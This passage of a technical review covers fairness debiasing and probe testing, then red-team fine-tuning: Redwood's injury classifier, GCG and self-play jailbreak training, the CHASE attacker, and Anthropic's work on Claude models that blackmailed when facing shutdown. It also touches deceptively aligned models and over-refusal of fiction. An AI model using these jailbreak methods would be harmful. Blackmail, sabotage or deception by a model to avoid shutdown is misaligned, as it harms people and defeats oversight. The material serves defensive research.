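Equalized odds has no such minimum, because a perfect predictor satisfies it whatever the base rates are. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy parity, which requires equal overall error rates. But hiding the attribute does not necessarily produce accuracy parity. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the difference between men's and women's error rates was 11.5 points without debiasing and 10.6 points at a weight of 5.

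### Methods with stated guarantees

LEACE removes the linear traces of an attribute without training an adversary. It first rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. It then deletes the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. This makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representation, measured by average squared distance. A formula computes the edit directly, so the developer doesn't have to tune an adversarial weight or wait for training to converge.

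The guarantee covers only linear predictors. In the exclusive-or example, the averages are already equal, so LEACE would leave both bits unchanged. Even a linear score can discriminate once someone applies a threshold to it. A rule that approves everyone with at least one 1 approves all of group 1 and half of group 0, although the average score is the same in both groups. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives another small example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. The paper's method maps the members of one group exactly onto those of the other, so no adversary can tell the groups apart.

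The developer must also decide whether to make the averages equal overall or only among people with the same outcome, a choice that mirrors the one between demographic parity and equalized odds. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that these two aims conflict. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average representations of people with and without the outcome, and suppose they are the same in both groups. Let β be the difference between the groups' base rates. The groups' overall averages then differ by

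$$\beta\,(m_1-m_0)$$

If the base rates differ, this is zero only when m₁ = m₀, and then a linear predictor can't learn the outcome either. He and colleagues tested a version of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each outcome. On chest X-rays, they wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while still detecting a collapsed lung. Their version recovered most of the accuracy that linear predictors had lost under LEACE. Both versions guarantee equal averages only on the data used to calculate them.

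A guarantee that covers every later classifier requires an upper limit on BA*, the best adversary's balanced accuracy. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) obtains one by restricting the representation to a small number of values. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same representation. The tree is trained to predict the outcome while keeping the groups mixed. The developer then uses held-out data to count how many members of each group fall into each cell. Confidence intervals computed from these counts give an upper limit on BA*, and therefore on the parity gap.

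In the one-bit example, suppose the 60% and 40% were measured on 1,000 people from each group. Each figure could be off by about three percentage points, so the developer could be 95% confident that no decision based on the bit has a parity gap above about 0.26. A neural representation gives almost every person a different value, so this kind of counting is impossible.

On the medical records that Madras and colleagues also used, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had 79.3% accuracy and a measured parity gap of 26.2 points, against a certified limit of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all 24 had gaps below the limit. The certificate depends on later cases coming from the same population as the data used for the counts, and on the classifier using only the representation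 as input.

The restriction lowers accuracy somewhat. The best classifiers trained on FARE representations were up to 1.5 points less accurate than those trained on the original data. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. When Jovanović and colleagues reused representations for new medical predictions, one classifier with a measured gap of at most 20 points had a certified limit of 73 points.

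## Testing a debiased model with new probes and new populations

Most neural representations come without a certificate like FARE's, so developers have to look for the attribute themselves once training has ended. A thorough test has five steps:

1. Freeze the model, and save its representations and outputs for people whose protected attribute the developer knows.
2. Train several new probes on each: a linear one, one with the same design as the training adversary, and a larger one. Test them on people who appear in neither the model's training data nor the probes'.
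3. Compare the probes' balanced accuracy with chance, and with what the same probes achieve on a model trained without an adversary.
4. Calculate approval and error rates for each group from the model's actual decisions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on data from another place or a later period.

If a probe reaches a balanced accuracy of 56%, the bound given earlier implies that a later user of the representation could create a parity gap of at least 12 percentage points. Even if every probe tested fails, the possible gap could still be large, because only the best possible adversary's accuracy sets an upper limit on it.

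### A fresh probe against the training adversary

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that the training adversary's own score cannot replace this test. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, after removing the emojis and user names that revealed the answer. The protected attributes were race, with dialect as a stand-in, and the gender and age group of 436 Twitter users. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

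When they trained the sentiment network to hide race, the adversary's accuracy soon dropped to about 50% and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. They then froze the encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation, and trained a new probe with the same design as the adversary on the same tweets. The probe predicted race correctly for 56.0% of 10,000 development tweets, where sampling error is only about one percentage point. It probably did better because it learned from a fixed encoder, while the adversary had to keep adjusting to a changing one.

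In every combination tested, the adversary finished within about four points of chance, and the new probe did better than the adversary.

| Task and hidden attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary in training | Probe accuracy, adversary in training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
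| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some information, but the amount varied widely. In the sentiment network, the probe's advantage over chance fell from 14.5 points to 6.0. For gender, it fell only from 10.1 points to 8.5.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had hidden the attributes only in its training tweets. They trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, and accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%. The probe for race in the sentiment network reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training. Rare words, which training seldom updates, may have caused part of the leak. Tweets that nearly all of the probes classified the same way contained significantly rarer words than tweets on which they disagreed.

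Strengthening the adversary sometimes helped, but no setting worked best in every case and none removed the leak completely. In the sentiment network, using five adversaries at once reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task.

The results were less predictable when Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlate in the training data. A probe then reached 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. Larger adversaries made the leak worse than the standard one did, with the probe reaching between 63.8% and 69.4%. A developer who enlarges the adversary therefore needs to run the probes again.

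### Whether the leak exists outside the sample

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked whether any of these probes' findings would hold for other people. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then applied the probes to text from other sources. The table shows the probes' accuracy after adversarial training.

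| Test data | Gender | Age |
|---|---:|---:|
| New authors from the original Twitter collection | 53.7% | 53.5% |
| 100 other Twitter authors | 52.6% | not tested |
| A second Twitter dataset | 50.7% | not tested |
| Blogs | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 48.3% | 50.2% |

Outside the original collection, the probes' accuracy was close to chance, except for age in blogs. Barrett and colleagues also asked 28 people to guess the authors' gender from the tweets that the probes had classified most confidently, and the ratings did not differ significantly between male and female authors. The researchers concluded that the probes relied on correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new data.

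Their study weakens the claim about gender and age more than the claim about race. They did not retest race, where Elazar and Goldberg had found the largest leak and confirmed one result on a large set of new tweets. Dialect is also part of the language, so it is more likely than an accidental association with gender to show up in other samples. Even for gender and age, the probes stayed above chance on new authors from the original collection.

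A probe may also fail to transfer even though the attribute is still readable. Barrett and colleagues trained their probes on one collection and tested them on others. A new probe trained on labeled data from the new population could find different cues. A tester should therefore apply the old probe to see whether the same cues persist, and train a new one to see whether the attribute is readable in the new population.

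The transfer test provides little evidence about whether adversarial training worked, because probes of the ordinary network transferred just as badly. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as "orthogonal" to the earlier paper's main finding that adversarial debiasing does not always remove bias. That finding still stands, because a new probe succeeded on the same frozen encoder on which the adversary had failed. But a developer who finds a leak in one sample should not assume that it will affect people elsewhere.

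### Why a probe can mislead

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, identify a different problem. A probe for the attribute may partly rely on the task's features, and they prove that this can happen even when the attribute's own features would give perfect accuracy.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, an attribute feature and a task feature. Four people have the values (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1), and the sign of the attribute feature gives their group. A probe that uses only the attribute feature classifies everyone correctly, and the nearest person is at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe that adds the two features also classifies everyone correctly, but the nearest person is at distance √2, or about 1.41. Training favors the sum because linear classifiers trained for long enough on separable data tend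 toward the boundary that makes this distance largest. The task feature gets half the weight because its sign happens to match the group for the two people nearest the first probe's boundary.

This matters for any method that uses a probe to decide what to remove. Null-space projection trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats. In the example, the first deletion moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which destroys the task information for those two people. The other two move to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so their attribute is still readable. Kumar and colleagues ran the method on classifiers that did not use the attribute. Whenever the attribute and the task label were correlated, the method eventually reduced accuracy to chance or close to it.

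Adversarial training can fail in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues analyze a frozen encoder followed by a trainable linear layer. Under their assumptions, a representation that still depends on the attribute can separate the task labels by a wider margin than one that doesn't, without making the adversary any more accurate. The training loss can then be lower for the representation that depends on the attribute.

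The proof covers only this simplified case, but they also trained the encoder in their experiments with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. On two Twitter datasets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the classifier's reliance on gender or race. In another task, it caused a classifier to start relying on an unwanted feature that it had not relied on before.

Kumar and colleagues also show that 50% is sometimes the wrong target for a probe's accuracy. If the task label matches the attribute in 80% of cases, a probe can predict the attribute 80% of the time from a representation that contains only the task label. Strengthening the adversary until the probe falls to 50% would then require destroying task information. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by training and testing their probes on balanced data. In the unbalanced example, a drop to 80% still does not prove that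 the attribute's own features are gone.

A probe also can't show whether the classifier uses what the probe finds. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues object to treating every leak as a failure of adversarial training, and they propose measuring the classifier's behavior instead. Their spuriousness score looks at the people for whom the usual correlation between attribute and label does not hold:

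$$\psi(f)=\left|1-\frac{\text{Acc}_f(S_{\min})}{\text{Acc}^*(S_{\min})}\right|$$

Here S_min is that minority of cases, Acc_f is the tested classifier's accuracy on them, and Acc* is the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use the attribute. If most men in the data repaid their loans and most women did not, S_min consists of the women who repaid and the men who did not. If the tested classifier is 60% accurate on these cases and the one that doesn't use the attribute is 75% accurate, the score is 0.20.

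The developer approximates the clean classifier by training on data from only one group, so that the attribute can't help predict the label. The score is an estimate because that classifier has less data to learn from and may work poorly for the other group. In a synthetic task where Kumar and colleagues could change the attribute directly and measure the effect on the prediction, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with that measurement.

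### Leakage from the representation and from the output

A protected attribute can be much easier to read from a model's hidden layer than from its predictions. Han and colleagues used linear probes on balanced test data to measure how well dialect could be read from each in their sentiment classifiers. The last two columns show the accuracy gap between the dialects on happy tweets, as in the earlier table, and on sad tweets.

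| Method | Task accuracy | Probe on hidden layer | Probe on output | Gap, happy tweets | Gap, sad tweets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 85.6% | 70.1% | 31.8 | 48.4 |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 84.3% | 61.5% | 13.0 | 28.6 |
| Null-space projection | 68.5% | 66.6% | 66.2% | 25.1 | 40.7 |

Adversarial training hardly changed what the probe could detect about dialect in the hidden layer, but it substantially reduced what the output revealed. This is possible because the output layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden units and can give little weight to those that reveal dialect. Anyone with access to the hidden layer can still read those units.

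Null-space projection removed much more information about the protected attribute from the hidden layer, at least for linear probes, but the classifier's decisions remained less fair. Orgad and Belinkov say projection methods prevent leakage better than adversarial training does. Han and colleagues' results support this for the representation but not for the output.

Developers who share a representation with other companies therefore need to test it directly. A lender that releases only decisions should care most about the decisions, as long as nobody later trains another model on the representation. Han and colleagues point out that neither method is adequate for privacy, because dialect could still be predicted well above chance from both the representation and the output.

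When the test data are unbalanced, even correct outputs reveal something about the attribute. Wang and colleagues used photographs in which some objects appear more often with women than with men. A probe given only the true list of objects predicted the person's gender correctly 67.7% of the time. A model's mistakes weaken this signal, so the researchers added random errors to the true lists until the lists were only as accurate as the model's predictions. The probe's accuracy on those lists, 60.5%, was a fair baseline.

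The probe reached 70.5% on the ordinary model's outputs, 9.9 points above the baseline of 60.6%. After adversarial training at the last convolutional layer, it reached 64.9%, 4.6 points above a baseline of 60.3%. Comparing that result with 50% instead would make the remaining leak look much larger, at 14.9 points. The choice of probe made little difference in this case, since four designs scored between 68.8% and 71.0% on the ordinary model's outputs.

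Research on language models gives little reason to treat a debiased representation as evidence of fair decisions, so a developer who wants equal error rates across groups has to measure those rates directly. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) cites earlier work that found the two uncorrelated. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) emphasize the need to align the training objective with the fairness goal.

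### Debiasing at one hospital and testing at others

In medical images, attribute leakage did correlate with unfair decisions. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the protected attribute and the training method, which was sometimes adversarial. They then trained a simple probe on each model's frozen features to predict patients' age, race or sex. In the combinations they report, the more accurate the probe was, the more error rates differed between groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82.

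They measured fairness by the error most likely to delay treatment, which for a model that detects a disease is the share of sick patients it misses. For ordinary models detecting an enlarged heart, this share differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. Some models trained adversarially, or with extra weight on the worst-served group, closed this gap on other Boston patients while performing about as well overall.

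The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They compared each model's fairness in Boston with its fairness elsewhere, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute. In one combination the correlation was 0.98. In three it was positive but weak, and in five it was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Overall diagnostic performance transferred much more consistently, so a hospital that checked only performance could miss a loss of fairness.

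A gap can open because a new site affects one group more than another. An ordinary model trained in California to recognize healthy X-rays mislabeled sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. When Yang and colleagues tested it in Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Reporting the change for each group, and not only the size of the gap, shows where the new gap came from.

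Despite these failures, adversarial training did best on average when Yang and colleagues compared the fairness of training methods across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute. They selected one model for each method using only data from the original site in Boston, then measured how far it fell short of the fairest model available for each combination. When they chose among all methods, picking the model whose representation encoded the least information about the attribute also gave smaller fairness gaps at other sites than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. A probe can therefore help to choose between models before deployment, but an average over 42 combinations does not show that the chosen model will be fair at a particular hospital.

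Fairer models also did worse on other measures. When recognizing healthy X-rays, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The same risk score could then correspond to different actual risks in different groups.

### A 2026 test on mouse data

A debiased model can do better on new data even when an attribute is still easy to read from it. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from their gene activity. An adversary tried to identify each animal's sex, the tissue sampled, the measuring equipment and the source dataset. They updated the adversary five times in each training step to keep it strong. Its loss rose and then leveled off, as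 one would expect if the network were hiding the attributes.

After training, a logistic regression probe still recovered considerable information about all four attributes, though usually less when the adversary had more weight during training. Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary had too little capacity or that attributes were correlated with age in the data. Kumar and colleagues also describe the problem of correlated attributes, which a larger adversary would not solve.

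Paul and colleagues also tested the network on three datasets held out from training. With the adversary, the average error in predicted age varied less between datasets. However, three datasets are few, and the error could be consistent without being small. Giving the adversary more weight at first reduced the differences in error between tissues, but too much weight could increase them again. The study supports using adversarial training to make predictions more stable across laboratories, but it gives no direct evidence about fairness between groups of people.

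### Auditing a deployed system

The experiments above used research models and public datasets, not systems that lenders, employers or hospitals use. Elazar and Goldberg would have preferred to study credit, insurance or hiring, but in 2018 they knew of no public text dataset that included both the outcomes and the protected attributes. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests of clinical AI on outside data and relied on the developer's assessment.

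An outside auditor could calculate approval rates from decisions and group labels alone. Error rates also require the true outcomes, which a lender usually has only for the applicants it approved. To test the representation, the auditor would need access to the model's hidden layer, and ideally to a version trained without the adversary. The auditor would also have to repeat the measurements, because a result from the year of deployment may not hold once the applicants or patients change.

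## Fine-tuning a language model on failures that red teams find

Red-team fine-tuning doesn't need a formal description of the attacks that a developer wants to stop. It needs a rule for recognizing a failure and a supply of failures to train on. One round goes as follows:

1. Define the forbidden behavior precisely enough that different people would label the same output the same way.
2. Search for inputs that make the current model behave that way. The searchers may be people, people with software tools, or another model.
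3. Check and label what the search finds.
4. Train the model on those inputs with the responses it should have given.
5. Mix in ordinary requests during training, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.
6. Attack the updated model and repeat.

Redwood Research's injury-filter project followed this loop with human attackers, and the team later explained publicly why the results had disappointed them.

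### Redwood's injury filter

In Ziegler and colleagues' system, a language model generated a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of fan fiction. A classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system generated new sentences until the classifier accepted one. Injuries stood in for the catastrophic acts that a future AI system might commit. Ziegler and colleagues trained only the classifier, so in step 4 they gave it the correct label instead of a better response.

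Their definition covered any new injury to a person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. It also covered sentences that revealed that an earlier injury was worse than a reader would have expected. Illness and death counted as injuries. Contractors applied the labels, and the researchers treated "Unsure" as a yes.

The team searched for failures in three ways. First, contractors wrote passages by hand in a web interface that displayed the classifier's score. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased the passages that the classifier had wrongly accepted, and contractors labeled the paraphrases that it also accepted. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

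| Source of training data | Passages | Labeled as injuries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stories with machine-written endings | 166,210 | 10% |
| Passages written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed described an injury, but fewer than half of the passages they wrote by hand were labeled as describing one. Without the separate labeling step, the classifier would have been trained on many wrong labels.

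The largest improvement came before any adversarial training. The researchers collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 (2.4%) described an injury. They tested a baseline classifier, trained only on the ordinary stories, and set it to reject any passage it gave more than a 0.174% chance of describing an injury. It missed two of the injuries and rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. Of the roughly 72,700 passages it accepted, about 0.003% contained an injury. The strict cutoff reduced quality only slightly, as raters preferred the filtered system's sentences 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

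After training on all three kinds of attack, the classifier again missed two of the 2,447 injuries. The training helped only when people attacked the classifier, roughly halving the rate at which they found failures. With the rewriting tool, contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, compared with 13 for the baseline classifier. Without the tool, they needed 44 minutes instead of 20.

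The final classifier also caught many of the attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on those versions, which suggests that training removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

### The team's reassessment

Redwood's first post about these results presented them as progress toward safer AI. The team later added a note saying that the post's tone had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures or eliminated egregious ones. In the AXRP interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" and said that other kinds of attack probably still worked.

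Two follow-up experiments supported this. In one, a researcher spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass the strict cutoff. In the other, the team moved the cutoff to 50%, and the classifier accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set. Most of those rewrites described injuries, so the classifier had barely learned to recognize the kind of attack it had trained on.

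The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks. It could have learned to flag passages with signs of the rewriting tool without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere. Image classifiers trained on FGSM examples can fail in a similar way. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and kept using it, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. More frequent updates might have blocked the familiar tactics and forced contractors to write failures that looked like ordinary stories.

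The instructions to contractors may also have mattered. Contractors were asked to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, which favored ambiguous cases, so the training data contained few blatant injuries like the one in the follow-up test. The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and some of its errors probably came from misreading the story. The team did not test these explanations separately. It concluded that the project did not show adversarial training to be ineffective, because better choices might have produced a better result.

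### What a clean test proves

The project measured failures on random passages and failures that people deliberately searched for. A good result on one says little about the other.

For random inputs, the calculation is simple. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

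$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Random trials without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures still possible per million requests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 random trials can claim a failure rate below about 0.1%. If the model handles a million similar requests a day, it could still fail about a thousand times.

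Small counts also make it hard to compare models. With two failures among about 72,700 accepted passages, the 95% confidence interval for Redwood's baseline runs from about 0.0003% to 0.01%, and the final classifier's interval is almost the same. Adversarial training could have made random failures several times rarer or several times more common without the test detecting it. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling becomes very expensive for classifiers this reliable.

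The formula also assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, but an opponent can choose inputs that don't. Suppose a certain phrase always makes a model fail, but appears in only one ordinary request in a billion. The chance that 3,000 random trials include it is about three in a million, yet anyone who discovers the phrase can make the model fail every time.

Redwood's baseline classifier failed on about one in 36,000 of the passages it accepted, yet a contractor with the tool took 13 minutes to find a failure. The team estimated that finding one by random sampling would cost about $10,000 in labeling, while the contractor's time cost about $8.

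In the AXRP interview, Ziegler connects the two measurements to two ways in which a deceptively aligned model might misbehave. It could wait for a clear sign that training is over before misbehaving, and an adversarial search tries to supply such signs. Or it could fail at random, rarely enough that testers would probably see nothing but often enough that it would eventually fail in deployment. Random trials test for this second kind of failure, but the number of trials limits how low a failure rate they can rule out.

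### More rounds of attack

Redwood's team thought that more frequent updates would have helped. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) could run many more rounds because they automated the attacks. They turned language models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text, then uses the model's gradients to find replacements for them that push the model toward a wrong answer.

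In each round, the researchers created 200 attacks against the current model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

The protection carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end of the prompt, but less well to attacks that add text elsewhere. When the text was inserted nine-tenths of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it was placed at the beginning, no model resisted reliably, a weakness that testing only attacks at the end would have missed.

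More training did not give the defender a lasting advantage either. For each model size studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate with less than double the computation. Larger models shifted this balance toward the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues, but none of the models they tested had reached that point.

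### Attacker and defender in one model

Self-play updates the attacker and defender together, so neither has a fixed opponent to exploit. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single language model to play both roles. The attacker receives a simple request, harmful in half of the cases and harmless in the rest. It rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. The model then answers the rewritten request as the defender, and a second model judges the answer.

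The defender loses points for a harmful answer, and also for refusing a harmless request. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

The paper includes a theorem that, in a simplified version of this game, every answer the defender gives at a Nash equilibrium is safe. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can improve its result by changing only its own strategy. The judge's score runs from −1 to 1, with harmful answers scoring below zero and a plain refusal scoring exactly zero. If the defender gave a harmful answer to some prompt, the attacker would do best by sending prompts like that one, which would make the defender's average score negative. The defender could then do better by refusing every prompt and scoring zero, so the players could not have been at an equilibrium.

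"Safe" here means safe according to the judge, which can be wrong. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and their trained models still gave some harmful answers. They compared self-play with training the same defender on a fixed set of attacks. Both methods also included examples of ordinary conversation. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters.

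| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, harmful answers | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN jailbreaks, harmful answers | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| XSTest, safe requests answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The first four rows cover disguised or adversarial harmful requests. Self-play did better on three of these tests and about equally well on the fourth, without making the model refuse more of the safe requests in XSTest. But more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked, even though the training requests came from the same collection. An automated attacker that plans over several conversational turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

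One likely reason for the advantage is that self-play produced more varied attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. Redwood's contractors had also repeated their tactics against a classifier that seldom changed. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon avoided nearly all harmful answers in training but did worse on most outside tests.

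### CHASE and transfer between attack families

A varied set of attacks may also help a model resist methods that it never met in training. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested this with separate attacker and defender models. They gave the attacker no examples of jailbreaks, only an instruction to rewrite a harmful request while preserving its intent. Its reward was

$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I$$

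where r is 1 if the target model refuses and 0 otherwise. The scores s and c measure how specific and convincing the answer is, and I measures how well it fulfills the original request. All three run from 0 to 1. Suppose the target answers with s = 0.8 and c = 0.6, but the rewrite has turned a question about making a weapon into one about the history of weapons, so I is only 0.1. The reward is then 0.07. If the two parts were added instead of multiplied, the attacker could earn a high reward for getting harmless answers.

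The defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at first complied with all of the successful rewrites used for training, so reinforcement learning had few refusals to reward and raised the refusal rate only to 48%. The researchers then sampled many answers to each rewrite and kept the best refusals. Where no refusals appeared, they had another model write them. They trained the defender directly on these refusals, along with equal numbers of refusals to plain harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary questions.

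They tested the defender on five attack methods that it had not trained on:

- PAIR revises its prompt after each refusal.
- TAP searches through a branching tree of prompts.
- AutoDAN evolves prompts by mutation.
- PAP uses persuasion techniques.
- The translation attack puts requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic.

The control was an identical defender trained the same way, but on PAIR attacks instead of the new attacker's rewrites. The scores below range from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer), and each is an average over two sets of requests.

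| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR | CHASE, one round | CHASE, three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

One round of CHASE reduced the average score by 43.2%, and three rounds by 76.0%. The comparison with the PAIR-trained defender is the strongest evidence that the choice of training attacks matters. That defender did very well against PAIR, but its average score on the other four attacks fell by only 9%, compared with 51% after one round of CHASE. A developer who trained and tested on PAIR alone would have chosen the defender that was weaker against TAP, AutoDAN and PAP.

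Neither defender improved against translation, and on one of the two sets of requests the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 after one round of CHASE. The attacker had not used translation, so the defender's training included nothing like it.

CHASE also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Markasserithodi and colleagues report no false refusals on 100 ordinary prompts, but these came from Alpaca, the same collection that supplied the ordinary questions for training. By the formula above, finding no refusals in 100 prompts is also consistent with a refusal rate of up to about 3% on similar prompts. On XSTest, which contains safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, the defender complied with only 44.4% of 250 prompts. Liu and colleagues measured 92.4% for the same model before any further training and 94.9% after self-play, although they may have judged the answers differently.

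The defender answered 76% of safe questions about definitions, but only 24% of those with figurative language and 8% of those set in games or fiction. Many jailbreaks use fictional settings, so the defender had apparently learned to treat fiction as a sign of a jailbreak. Redwood's team had suspected that its classifier had learned a similar shortcut. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that these refusals are understandable and may be an acceptable trade-off. They would be hard to accept in a writing assistant. The model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation and reasoning, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The refusals and the lower score were both measured after one round, so they do not show how large these side effects would be after three rounds, when the protection is stronger.

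### Training on cases like the test

In the work described so far, an attacker tried to obtain a harmful answer. Developers can use the same loop when a model misbehaves on its own initiative. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they faced shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behavior away and to check whether the improvement extended beyond the tests.

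The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios, in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the responses in the training data also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger version of this dataset, with about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

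These are large gains on the tests, but training on close copies of the test scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios before its release and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations very different from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

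In a different dataset, a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, so the model has no opportunity to do anything unethical itself. With only 3 million tokens, this dataset improved the test results as much as the 85 million tokens of similar scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in an automated audit. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each response before training to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behavior, and without this step the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

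Kutasov and colleagues still consider it reasonable to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, but they regard the blackmail tests as samples of a broader failure. Training on close copies of those tests can stop the blackmail without fixing the broader failure, and it makes the tests less useful for detecting that failure. A developer who trains this way needs other tests whose scenarios were not used to create or select the training data.

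## Testing a language model against attackers who adapt

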